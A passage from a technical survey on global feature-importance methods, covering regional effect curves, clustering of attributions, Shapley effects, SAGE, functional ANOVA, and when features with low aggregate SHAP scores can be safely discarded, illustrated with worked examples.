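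Real data split less cleanly. For a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, splitting the passengers with a tree of up to three levels removed 64% of the spread in the effect of age. Among men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival fell steeply between infancy and the age of 20 to 30. Among women who had expensive tickets or travelled in the upper or middle class, predicted survival was high at every age and rose slightly up to 30. The other 36% of the spread remained within the regions, so the regional curves do not describe every passenger well.

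REPID produces different regions for each feature, which can be hard to follow when several features matter. GADGET, the method of Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, adds up R over a chosen set of features and finds one set of regions for all of them. It can use ALE or SHAP curves instead of partial dependence. They tested it on a neural network trained to predict 3·X1 + X3 where X3 is positive and −3·X1 + X3 elsewhere. The average curve for X1 was almost flat, and one split near X3 = 0 removed nearly all the spread.

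### Grouping similar explanations

Clustering methods start from the explanations and look for groups of rows that resemble each other. The group expected Hessian of Cui and colleagues, by contrast, clusters the inputs. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, introduced Global Attribution Mapping, which has four steps:

1. Compute the local attributions for each row, take their absolute values and divide by their sum, so that each feature has a share of the total.
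2. Measure the distance between every two rows by how differently they rank the features, with more weight on features that have large shares.
3. Divide the rows into K groups with K-medoids, a clustering method that represents each group by its most central member.
4. Report the central member's shares and the size of each group.

In a test with two features, A alone determined the class in half of the cases and B alone in the other half. Using attributions from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, the method split 2,000 test cases into a group of 953 in which A had 93% of the attribution and a group of 1,047 in which B had 95%. A single average would have given each feature about half. With integrated gradients and a baseline that gave a neutral prediction, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members, so the apparent size of a subpopulation can depend heavily on the attribution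 method.

Global Attribution Mapping cannot separate effects of opposite sign, because it takes the absolute values of attributions before comparing them. In the running example, the input (2, −1, 1, −2) has attributions 2, 0, −1 and −1 with standard normal baselines. Changing x4 from −2 to 2 reverses the slope of x3 and gives attributions 2, 0, 1 and 1. Both inputs have absolute attribution shares of 50%, 0%, 25% and 25%, so the distance between them is zero.

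Amoukou and Brunel cluster a different quantity in their 2026 method, R-LOCO. They retrain the model without each feature in turn and record how much each row's prediction error increases. They group rows with similar increases in error and average the increases within each group. One of their tests used a function equal to X1 + X2 where X6 is negative and X3 + X4 where it is positive. R-LOCO identified the two active features correctly 97% of the time, compared with a reported 41% for SHAP.

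SHAP gives credit to inactive features here because it also averages over cases in which X6 is unknown. Where X6 is negative, the exact SHAP values for X1 and X2 are three-quarters of the features' own values, and those for X3 and X4 are one-quarter. Ranking X1 to X5 by the absolute size of their SHAP values would identify about 80% of the active features, so the reported 41% seems too low and the real advantage of R-LOCO is probably smaller than reported.

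Amoukou and Brunel point out that squared losses also hide the sign of an effect. For the function X2·sgn(X1), where sgn(X1) is 1 when X1 is positive and −1 when it is negative, both features have a loss of X2² in both regimes. They propose adding the signed change in the prediction to the data for clustering, but this does not separate the regimes if X2 is symmetric about zero. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have an output of 1 and the same losses and signed changes, yet the slope for X2 is 1 at the first input and −1 at the second. Clustering the slopes would separate the two regimes.

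### Building the regions into the model

Instead of explaining a complicated model by region, an analyst can train a model that consists of regional curves. The starting point is a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and therefore cannot represent interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, which gives a feature several curves and uses a small decision tree on the other features to choose among them:

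prediction = constant + sum over features j of fj,r(xj), where r is the region that the other features select

To find the regions, CALM first trains an accurate black-box model, then uses the spread criterion from GADGET to grow a separate tree for each feature that interacts strongly. It keeps only the trees that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the black-box model, because x3 and x4, for example, do not both need a tree to represent the same product. Finally, it fits the curves to the original data.

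In a CALM for bike rentals, the hour of day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am it contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. The plot shows both numbers, whereas a single curve would blend them.

On 24 real datasets, CALM was more accurate than a standard additive model on 11 and about equally accurate on 13. Compared with an additive model that also includes surfaces for pairs of features, it was more accurate on one dataset, about equally accurate on 12 and less accurate on 11. However, CALM was easier to read in a study with 25 participants, who correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour using its curves and 34% using the pairwise model's heatmaps. All participants saw the two formats in the same order, so practice could account for some of the difference.

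### The cost of more regions

Every extra region gives the reader more to check. A model with 20 features and four curves per feature has 80 curves. In the regression experiments with CALM, trees of depth one closed a median of 17% of the accuracy gap between the additive model and the black box, on datasets with a gap. Depth two closed 37% and depth three 49%, but the median number of interactions to read roughly doubled at each step, from 1.9 to 4.5 and then 9.6.

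Smaller regions also leave fewer rows to average. In the four-region split of x3·x4, each outer region contains 16% of the population, or about 163 of 1,000 rows. If the local effects vary equally within all regions, an average over 163 rows has a standard error about 2.5 times as large as one over the full sample. This sampling error adds to any error in the model's own curves.

A search for regions can also find them in noise. Splitting a region never increases R, because each part gets its own mean curve, so a lower R alone is not evidence of an interaction. Suppose the slopes at 100 rows vary randomly around 0 and are unrelated to any of 20 candidate features. If the analyst tries splitting the rows at each feature's median and keeps the best split, that split removes about 5% of the spread on average. The mean slopes in the two halves then differ by about 0.4 standard deviations and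 usually have opposite signs. Trying every threshold makes the false difference larger.

Analysts can guard against this by choosing the regions on one part of the data and computing the regional averages on another. To detect noise that the model has learned, they also need to refit the model. When the researchers refitted CALM on five overlapping subsets of each dataset, 71% of the 376 features had the same tree structure every time. This figure includes features that never split, so it probably overstates how stable the regions are.

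## Should the average be taken before or after the Shapley calculation?

To compute a mean absolute SHAP value, an analyst applies the Shapley formula to every prediction and then averages the absolute values of the results. The analyst can instead define one game whose payoff describes the whole population, such as the variance of the model's output or its average error, and apply the formula once.

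Averaging before or after the Shapley calculation gives the same result if nothing else changes, because a Shapley value is a weighted sum of payoffs. The average of the Shapley values of many games is therefore the Shapley value of the average game. The results differ when a step that removes the signs, such as squaring, moves from one side of the Shapley calculation to the other. In the running example, f = x1 + x2² + x3·x4, the Shapley calculation splits the product x3·x4 equally between x3 and x4. Squaring these halves and then averaging gives each feature 1/4, whereas squaring the whole product first gives an average of 1, so each feature gets 1/2.

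### Dividing up the variance

Shapley effects come from a game with the payoff

v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | XS])

This is the variance of the best prediction of the model's output using only the features in S. It is 0 when S is empty and equals the full variance of the output when S contains every feature. Owen proposed this game in 2014. In *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) named the resulting scores Shapley effects and studied them for dependent features.

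In the running example, adding x1 to S raises the payoff by 1 and adding x2 raises it by 2, whichever features S already contains. Adding x3 raises it by 1 if x4 is already in S and doesn't change it otherwise. Since x4 comes before x3 in half of the orders, the Shapley effect of x3 is 0.5, and so is that of x4. The four effects add up to 4, the variance of the output.

With independent features, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains, the features in an interaction share its variance equally. Each Shapley effect then lies between two Sobol indices, the first-order index (the variance that a feature explains alone) and the total index:

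| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index, unnormalised | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean squared SHAP value | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Shapley effect | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Total Sobol index, unnormalised | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Only the Shapley effects add up to the variance. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) notes that when the Sobol indices don't sum to the variance, it can be hard to judge which of two inputs matters more.

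Dependence between features makes the Sobol indices even harder to interpret. Take again the model whose output is x1, where x1 and x2 have correlation 0.8. The first-order indices are 1 and 0.64, which add up to more than the variance of 1, while the total indices are 0.36 and 0, which add up to less. The Shapley effects are 0.68 and 0.32, which add up to 1, but x2 receives 0.32 even though the model does not use it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists this as a drawback. It also lists that a Shapley effect does not separate interaction from dependence, so the 0.32 alone does not show whether x2 takes part in an interaction or is only correlated with x1.

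Exact Shapley effects require a lot of computation. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) introduced algorithms that reduce the computation from k!·k to 2^k for k inputs, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten inputs.

### The covariance identity

An analyst who already has conditional SHAP values for a dataset doesn't need a second Shapley calculation, because

Shapley effect of feature j = Cov(φj(X), f(X))

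To prove this, write mS for E[f(X) | XS]. Among inputs that share the values of the features in S, mS is constant and equals the average output. The mean of mS·f(X) is therefore the mean of mS², which gives Cov(mS, f(X)) = Var(mS). The SHAP value φj is a weighted sum of the differences mS∪{j} − mS over the sets S that exclude j. Its covariance with f(X) is therefore the same weighted sum with each m replaced by its variance, which is the Shapley effect of feature j.

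The proof does not assume independence. In the correlated example, the conditional SHAP values are x1 − 0.4·x2 and 0.4·x2, and their covariances with the output x1 are 0.68 and 0.32.

Completeness turns the identity into a comparison with mean squared SHAP values. The output minus its mean is the sum of all the SHAP values, so

Shapley effect of j = mean of φj² + sum over the other features k of Cov(φj, φk)

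In the running example, the SHAP value of x3 has a mean square of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.25 with the SHAP value of x4, which add up to 0.5. The covariance counts once for x3 and once for x4, which adds the 0.5 missing from the sum of the mean squares.

Mean squared SHAP values therefore favour features that act alone. If the coefficient of x1 were 0.6 instead of 1, x1 would rank above x3 by mean squared SHAP value (0.36 against 0.25) but below it by Shapley effect (0.36 against 0.5).

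The identity fails for interventional SHAP values when features are dependent. If the model is x1 − 0.5·x2 and the features have a correlation of 0.8, the interventional SHAP value of x2 is −0.5·x2. Its covariance with the output is −0.15, whereas the Shapley effect of x2 is 0.09. The covariances still add up to the output's variance, but a negative covariance can't be read as a share of that variance.

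Statisticians worked on dividing up variance long before SHAP. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) traces this work in regression to Lindeman and colleagues (1980) and Kruskal (1987), who did not mention the Shapley value.

### Dividing up the accuracy

Variance describes only the model's output, which may be wrong. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), whose payoff is the reduction in the model's average loss:

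v(S) = E[loss(E[f(X)], Y)] − E[loss(mS, Y)]

Here Y is the true outcome. The first term is the loss when the model always outputs its mean prediction, and the second is the loss when it is given only the features in S. SAGE values add up to the total improvement over the mean prediction, and a feature that makes predictions worse can have a negative value.

SAGE values are Shapley effects when the loss is squared error and the model's own output replaces Y. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) derives the same link by writing the explained variance as a constant minus the squared error from predicting f(X) with mS. Frye and colleagues' global Shapley values have the same structure, but use the probability of the true label in place of the loss.

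Because of linearity, a SAGE value is also the average of local SHAP values for the loss. Covert and colleagues avoid computing those local values one by one. Their algorithm spreads the work over the dataset:

1. Draw a random row with its outcome, and a random order of the features. Start from the mean prediction and its loss.
2. Reveal the features one at a time in that order. After each one, fill in the missing features from several background rows, average the model's outputs and compute the loss of this average.
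3. Credit each feature with the fall in loss that follows when the algorithm reveals it.
4. Repeat for many rows and orders, and average the credits.

Suppose the outcome equals the running example's output, the loss is squared error and the row is (2, −1, 1, −2), where the output is 1. The mean prediction is also 1, so the starting loss is 0. Add the features in the order x3, x1, x4, x2, averaging over the whole population as background. Adding x3 leaves the prediction at 1, x1 raises it to 3, x4 returns it to 1 and x2 leaves it there. The loss therefore rises from 0 to 4 with x1 and falls back to 0 with x4. This single draw gives x1 a value of −4, x4 a value of 4 and the others 0, and only the average over many draws is informative.

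Covert and colleagues' definition fills in missing features as conditional SHAP does, but the algorithm they ran fills them in as interventional SHAP does. As a result, two perfectly correlated features always have equal scores under the definition, even if the model uses only one of them, while the algorithm gives a score of 0 to a feature that the model ignores.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises SAGE for crediting unused features that are correlated with important ones and giving most features a nonzero score. The first objection applies to SAGE as defined, but not to the version Covert and colleagues ran.

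### How SAGE performed

Covert and colleagues tested whether the sum of the importance scores in a set of features is a good estimate of the set's predictive value. They drew 5,000 random subsets of features for each of four datasets and 1,500 for MNIST, trained a new model on each subset, and correlated the model's performance with the sum of its features' scores. The scoring methods they compared included permutation tests, models trained on one feature at a time, and ablation, which retrains the model without one feature.

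| Method | Bank marketing | Bike demand | Credit quality | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.9937 | 0.9815 | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | 0.4868 |
| Permutation test | 0.9918 | 0.9798 | 0.9571 | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| One feature at a time | 0.9666 | 0.9587 | 0.9542 | 0.8718 | 0.4865 |
| Ablation | 0.9779 | 0.9651 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |

SAGE was best on three datasets and second on the other two, but its lead over permutation tests was never more than 0.003. High correlations are also easy to reach in this test because the subsets varied in size, and a larger subset usually has a higher total score and produces a better model. Ablation failed on the datasets with many features because other features can replace almost any single gene or pixel.

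In a second test on MNIST, the researchers retrained models on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. SAGE was best at finding important pixels, while scoring one feature at a time was best at finding unimportant ones. Neither test included mean absolute SHAP values, so the tests do not show which way of computing a global score is better.

The speed advantage is clearer. Computing the same scores by averaging local SHAP values for the loss took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations. Part of the gap arises because every local explanation was run until it was precise. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that a looser standard would narrow the gap, but the local explanations would then be too noisy to use on their own.

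### Relying on a feature that does not help

Mean absolute SHAP values and Shapley effects measure how much the output depends on a feature. SAGE measures how much the feature contributes to accuracy, which requires true outcomes. For squared error and conditional SHAP values, a short formula connects the two questions:

SAGE value of j = Shapley effect of j + 2·Cov(φj(X), Y − f(X))

Expanding the squared error (Y − mS)² gives Y² − 2·Y·mS + mS², so the payoff is 2·Cov(mS, Y) − Var(mS), apart from terms that are the same for every S. By the same argument as for the covariance identity, this becomes 2·Cov(φj, Y) − Cov(φj, f(X)) for feature j, and rearranging gives the formula.

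The last term of the formula is the covariance between a feature's contributions and the model's errors. If the contributions are too large, the model overshoots and the errors tend to have the opposite sign, which lowers the SAGE value. Suppose the true outcome is x1 + x2, with independent standard normal features, and the model is x1 + b·x2:

| Coefficient b | Mean absolute SHAP value of x2 | Shapley effect of x2 | SAGE value of x2 |
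|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 9 | −3 |

At b = 2, x2 accounts for 80% of the variance of the output but does not lower the loss, because including it changes the model's error from x2 to −x2, which is just as large. The SAGE value of 0 would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether x2 affects the model's decisions, and the other two scores would mislead a developer who wants to know whether it improves the predictions.

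The Shapley effect and the SAGE value agree at b = 1, where the model is correct. Covert and colleagues prove that the two always agree for squared error if the model predicts the mean outcome given each input. If a classifier's probabilities are exactly right and the loss is cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label), a feature's SAGE value is a weighted average of the information about the label that the feature adds to sets of other features.

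SAGE values and Shapley effects also agree on training data that a model has memorised, because the model's errors there are zero. This agreement is misleading, since even a feature that the model uses only to fit noise has a SAGE value equal to its Shapley effect. Covert and colleagues computed importance on held-out test data.

Because SAGE values depend on outcomes, they can help find faulty data. Covert and colleagues corrupted one feature at a time in test data from a bank's marketing campaign, for example by moving every month forward by one or recording call durations in seconds instead of minutes. The SAGE value of the shifted month fell far below its value in the validation data, and the SAGE value of duration also changed visibly. A mean absolute SHAP value might miss the shifted months, since the model can still respond strongly to a wrong month.

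### Functional ANOVA as a common language

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is the decomposition of a model behind the Sobol indices. Its term for a set S of features is

fS = E[f(X) | XS] − sum of fT over all smaller sets T inside S

With independent features, both global scores follow from these terms:

mean squared SHAP value of j = sum over S containing j of Var(fS)/|S|²

Shapley effect of j = sum over S containing j of Var(fS)/|S|

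The only effect of squaring after the split is the extra factor of |S|. Summed over its features, a pairwise interaction therefore contributes only half of its variance to the mean squares, and a three-feature interaction only a third. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, prove a related formula in which each term is divided by √|S| and the variance of the sum is the Shapley effect. For x3, this sum is x3·x4/√2, whose variance is 0.5.

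Fumagalli and colleagues use functional ANOVA to organise a wide range of explanation methods by three choices. The first is whether to fill in missing features with a single baseline, by the method of interventional SHAP or by that of conditional SHAP. The second is whether the payoff is based on one prediction, the variance of the predictions or the loss. The third is how much of each interaction to credit to a feature. In the running example, the variance credited to x3 is 0 if interactions don't count, 0.5 with the Shapley value and 1 if they count in full.

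In this scheme, SHAP, Shapley effects and SAGE all use the Shapley value but apply it to different payoffs. The scheme makes each method's assumptions explicit without ranking the methods. When features are dependent, covariances between the terms distort the shares of variance.

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* handles dependence between features by requiring each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features. The paper proves an explicit formula for these terms when the features are continuous and bounded and their joint density stays between two positive limits. On six real datasets, single-feature and pairwise terms accounted for at least 85% of the variance of every model's output.

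The paper also compares two global feature rankings on five of the datasets, one based on the mean absolute value of each feature's own term and the other on its mean absolute SHAP value. The average rank correlations were 0.913 with TreeSHAP, 0.934 with KernelSHAP and 0.930 with DeepSHAP, three algorithms for computing SHAP values. As the paper notes, this agreement does not make the local attributions equivalent or show that either ranking is accurate. Both rankings average absolute values after a local calculation, so the comparison also provides no evidence about Shapley effects or SAGE.

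The lowest correlation, 0.762, was for a tree model of bike rentals. The day of the week accounted for 1.5% of the total importance when only its own term counted, but 9.9% by SHAP value. An interaction with the hour of the day would explain the difference, since SHAP includes a share of each interaction and the single-feature term does not.

### From one prediction to the whole population

Borgonovo and colleagues arrange the games in a hierarchy from local to global, which starts with the single-baseline, interventional and conditional versions of SHAP. Squaring the distance between the conditional expected output and the overall mean gives another local game:

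v(S) = (E[f(X) | XS = xS] − E[f(X)])²

The average of this payoff over all inputs is the explained variance. By linearity, the Shapley values of the squared game average to the Shapley effects, a result that Borgonovo and colleagues credit to Mase and colleagues. So Shapley effects are also averages of local values, provided that the squaring is done before the Shapley calculation.

These local values measure something different from SHAP values. At the input (2, −1, 1, −2), they are 4/3 for x1, 0 for x2 and −2/3 each for x3 and x4. They add up to 0 because the prediction equals the population mean. On balance, x1 moves the expected prediction away from the mean, and x3 and x4 bring it back.

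Borgonovo and colleagues warn that averaging absolute SHAP values can be an ad hoc choice, since an analyst could just as well report the largest value or the 95th percentile. They recommend looking at the local values before averaging them, and comparing the average with a score that describes the whole dataset from the start.

They applied this advice to a neural network that predicts medical insurance premiums for 986 people from ten features. Age had the largest Shapley effect across the whole dataset, but organ transplants had the largest effect among people aged 30 to 40. The local results suggest this is because age lowered premiums for people under 30 and raised them for people over 50, so it did little to distinguish people in their thirties from the average policyholder.

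The two kinds of game gave opposite signs for the interaction between age and the number of past surgeries. In the game for single predictions, being over 50 and having had at least two surgeries together raised the premium by more than the two features did separately. In the variance game, the interaction was strongly negative, because age and surgeries provide overlapping information about the premium.

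## Can a feature with a small average score be discarded?

Analysts often rank features by mean absolute SHAP value and then ignore or remove the lowest-ranked ones. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list ten recent scientific papers that use these scores. One selected 4 of 32 features for closer study in wastewater treatment, and another selected 20 of 48 medical variables that predict physiological age. Most of these papers select features for further study instead of deleting the rest, but they could still overlook an important feature if a model can rely on a feature with a low score.

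Bhattacharjee and colleagues define a feature as safe to discard on a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features have the same output. This definition concerns the existing model's output, not the accuracy of a model retrained without the feature. In the running example, f = x1 + x2² + x3·x4, no feature is safe to discard on the whole population.

### A zero score for a feature that matters

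A feature can be unsafe to discard even if its interventional SHAP value is exactly 0 at every data point. In the main example of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the data form a ring in two dimensions. The output depends on both features, but the SHAP value of the first is 0 at every point on the ring.

A smaller example shows the same effect. Suppose the model is x1·(1 − 4·x2²) and the data consist of four equally common inputs:

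| x1 | x2 | Output | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the input (1, 0), if x1 becomes known first, SHAP fills in x2 from the data, where it is 0 half of the time and 1 or −1 otherwise. The output is 1 when x2 is 0 and −3 otherwise, which averages to −1, so learning x1 lowers the expected output from 0 to −1. If x2 is already known, learning x1 raises the expected output from 0 to 1, which cancels the first change.

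The output of −3 comes from the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), which never occur in the data. A model's behaviour on such inputs can therefore hide its dependence on a feature. Here the output equals x1 at every real input, so x2 is safe to discard and x1 is not. Mean absolute SHAP values rank the two features in the wrong order, giving 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues find their examples with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. This works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They divide the plane into a grid, require the SHAP value of x1 to be 0 in every cell that contains data, and maximise the difference in output between two cells with the same x2. If they also require the SHAP value to be 0 in the cells without data, the program finds no function that depends on x1.

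### Guarantees on the product distribution

That last result reflects a theorem by Bhattacharjee and colleagues about the product distribution, which keeps each feature's own distribution but makes the features independent. Its support therefore includes every combination of values that the features take separately. A feature is safe to discard on this support if and only if its interventional SHAP value is 0 at every point in it. In the four-input example, the support has nine points, and the SHAP value of x1 at (1, 1) is −2, which shows that the function depends on x1. When features are already independent, as in the running example, the ordinary SHAP values cover the whole support.

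The proof splits the SHAP value of feature i into A − B, where A is the weighted average of the payoffs with feature i known and B is the same average with it unknown. B never depends on xi. If the SHAP value is 0 everywhere, A equals B, so A does not depend on xi either. The remaining step is to show that the model does not depend on xi.

The step from the model to A is linear and turns functions that ignore xi into functions that ignore xi. If it is also invertible, only a model that ignores xi can produce an A that ignores xi. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove invertibility by using Lie theory to write all the averaging operations as triangular matrices with only zeros and ones on the diagonal. One of these operations leaves the model unchanged and has weight 1/d, where d is the number of features. The combined matrix is therefore triangular with every diagonal entry at least 1/d, so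 it is invertible.

The result for small but nonzero scores assumes that outputs lie between 0 and 1 and that both the baselines and the explained inputs are drawn from the product distribution. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most ε, some function of the other features approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²·ε.

Functional ANOVA gives a shorter proof of this bound. The smallest possible error is the feature's unnormalised total Sobol index. SHAP divides each ANOVA term equally among at most d features, so the mean squared SHAP value is at least the total index divided by d². The SHAP values lie between −1 and 1, so their mean square is at most ε.

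The factor d² makes the guarantee weak. With 20 features and a score of 0.001, the bound is 0.4, but an output between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. The covariance identity for Shapley effects leads to a better bound, d·ε/2, which is 0.01 in this case:

1. The Shapley effect averages the feature's contributions to explained variance over all orders. No contribution is negative, and the feature comes last in 1/d of the orders, so the effect is at least 1/d of the error from removing the feature.
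2. The effect is also the covariance of φ with the output. Since φ averages to 0, this equals the mean of φ·(f − ½), which is at most ε/2.

Interactions among many features can make this bound exact. Suppose each of d features is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the output is their product, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each feature's score is only 1/(2d), but removing any one feature loses all the output's variance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a similar case, in which every feature receives f(x)/d regardless of its value.

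The argument for d·ε/2 also works for exact conditional SHAP values on the real data, even when the features are dependent, so a feature with a conditional score of zero can be safely discarded on that data. In the four-input example, conditional SHAP ranks the features correctly, giving x1 a score of 0.5 and x2 a score of 0. But these values are hard to compute, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that conditional methods inherit the errors of the density estimates they use.

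### Permuting the columns

The remedy of Bhattacharjee and colleagues needs no change to SHAP software:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, so that every feature keeps its values but the rows are mixed.
2. Compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, with the same rows as the background.
3. Average the absolute SHAP values of each feature.

One possible shuffle of the four inputs gives the rows below. Their mean output is −1.

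| x1 | x2 | Output | Mean output if only x1 is known | Mean output if only x2 is known | SHAP value of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, learning x1 first leaves the expected output at −1, and learning x1 after x2 lowers it from 0 to −3, so the average change is −1.5. The score of x1 rises from 0 to 0.75, so an analyst would now keep it. With only four rows, one shuffle in six reproduces the original inputs and the misleading score of 0. This problem is much smaller in a large dataset, and repeating the shuffle reduces it further.

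The guarantee extends to KernelSHAP, an algorithm that estimates SHAP values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the payoffs of sampled sets of features. The bound becomes d²·(ε + η), where η is the difference between the average KernelSHAP score in the sample and its large-sample limit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say this result holds however well KernelSHAP approximates SHAP. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree in expectation, so this generality matters less than it seems. In practice, the theorem adds an allowance for sampling error.

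### Rows that could never occur

Shuffling creates unrealistic rows, so a feature may be kept because of model behaviour that never occurs on real data. In the shuffled table, x2 scores 0.5, although it is safe to discard on the real data. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) objects to mixing dependent features for a related reason. The output of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) has no clear meaning for a combination of values that is not a valid state.

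Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that ordinary interventional SHAP already evaluates the model on mixed inputs, so shuffling does not introduce a new kind of evaluation. Shuffling also makes exact zeros trustworthy, because a feature that is safe to discard on every combination of values is safe to discard on the real ones. They say better methods than SHAP exist for removing features, but SHAP is commonly used for this and they aim to make that practice sound. Shuffled scores may also be easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version of SHAP that samples every absent feature independently, although this makes unrealistic inputs more common.

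More seriously, the bound for small scores limits the average error on shuffled rows, not on real ones. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and uniform between 0 and 1. The model outputs x1 if the two features differ by less than 0.001, and 0.5 otherwise. On real data the output is always x1. After shuffling, only about 0.2% of rows have features that close together, and both scores are about 0.0006. An analyst who dropped both features would lose all the variation in the model's output on real data. The ordinary scores, averaged without shuffling, are 0.125 each, so in this example they are a better indication that the features matter.

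It is therefore worth computing both averages. A feature with a high score on either one needs further investigation before removal.

### Duplicated and redundant features

When two features are copies of each other, either one is safe to discard on the real data, but not both. Suppose a model outputs x1, which is standard normal, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. Interventional SHAP gives x1 a mean absolute score of 0.80 and x2 a score of 0, because the model uses only x1. Conditional SHAP gives each 0.40, because the first copy to become known gets all the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders.

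More copies dilute the scores further. With ten copies, each has a conditional score of 0.08 and ranks below an independent feature with coefficient 0.25, which scores 0.20. A cut-off between 0.08 and 0.20 would remove all ten copies, and with them the most important information in the model. Interventional SHAP has the same problem if training spreads the coefficient evenly over the copies. Removing one feature at a time and recomputing the scores avoids this problem, because the credit passes to the remaining copies.

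*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) argues that the Shapley axioms can work against the goals of feature selection. The symmetry axiom, for example, requires equal scores for features that contribute equally to every set of other features. Suppose A and B are duplicates that add 10 units of accuracy, whether used alone or together, and C always adds 4. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. Keeping the two highest-scoring features, A and B, adds 10 units, while keeping A and C would add 14. Splitting the credit equally between A and B is fair, but selection depends on what each feature adds to those already chosen.

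A redundant feature can even rank first. Suppose the model is x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent standard normal features, and a third feature, x3, is their sum plus noise of variance 2/3. The model ignores x3, and x3 adds no information about the output once x1 and x2 are known. Yet the Shapley effects of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.70, because x3 is the most informative feature on its own.

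In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) question why a feature's importance in a statistical model should depend on all its submodels. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, which matters because a cut-off for discarding features needs units that relate to the loss from removing them. In the example above, the loss from removing x3 from the full set is 0.

Conversely, a feature can be unrelated to the outcome but necessary for predicting it. Suppose a sensor reading x1 is the sum of the outcome and some interference, x2. The best prediction is x1 − x2, so discarding x2 would make the model worse, although x2 is independent of the outcome. The two become associated only among cases with the same x1, which is called collider bias. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) adds causal information to the calculation to remove such associations, and finds that some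 scores vanish or change sign. A scientist looking for causes may prefer these scores, but they would be a poor guide to which inputs the model needs.

### Does a zero gradient make a feature safe to discard?

If a feature's mean squared gradient is zero, the model's slope for that feature is zero at practically every data point. The feature is then safe to discard, provided that the features are independent, each feature's values fill an interval, and the model is smooth. This follows from the Poincaré bound, which is zero when the mean squared gradient is zero.

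Without these conditions, the guarantee can fail, as with a decision tree or a model that is flat within each of two separate clusters of data.

A similar problem arises with the ring, where a smooth model can have zero slope for x1 at every point and still give different outputs on the left and right sides. Two points at the same height on opposite sides have the same x2, but the straight line between them crosses the hole, where there are no data. Zero slopes therefore guarantee equal outputs only when a line parallel to the feature's axis connects the inputs without leaving the data.

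An advantage of gradients is that they don't depend on distant, unrealistic inputs. In the four-input example, the mean squared slopes are 5 for x1 and 0 for x2, which matches their roles in the real data. But gradients aren't guaranteed to give the right answer when the data points are isolated, as they are here.

### Impossibility theorems and averages

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently flexible classes of models, using individual explanations from any complete and linear attribution method to infer how a model behaves can do no better than random guessing. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

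In the running example, the term x2² has an attribution of 0 at x2 = 1 against standard normal baselines, but its slope there is 2. A constant model has the same attribution but a slope of 0. Completeness ties the attribution to the difference between the model's output at the input and its average output over the baselines, and that difference can stay the same while the model's behaviour near the input changes.

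Averaging can overcome this limitation for some questions. Although a zero attribution at one input reveals little, a feature whose attribution is zero at every point of the product distribution's support is irrelevant there. The theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues does not contradict the impossibility result, because it concerns the whole function and relies on the attributions at all these inputs. Averaging does not help with local questions, such as whether a small change in blood pressure would alter one patient's predicted risk.

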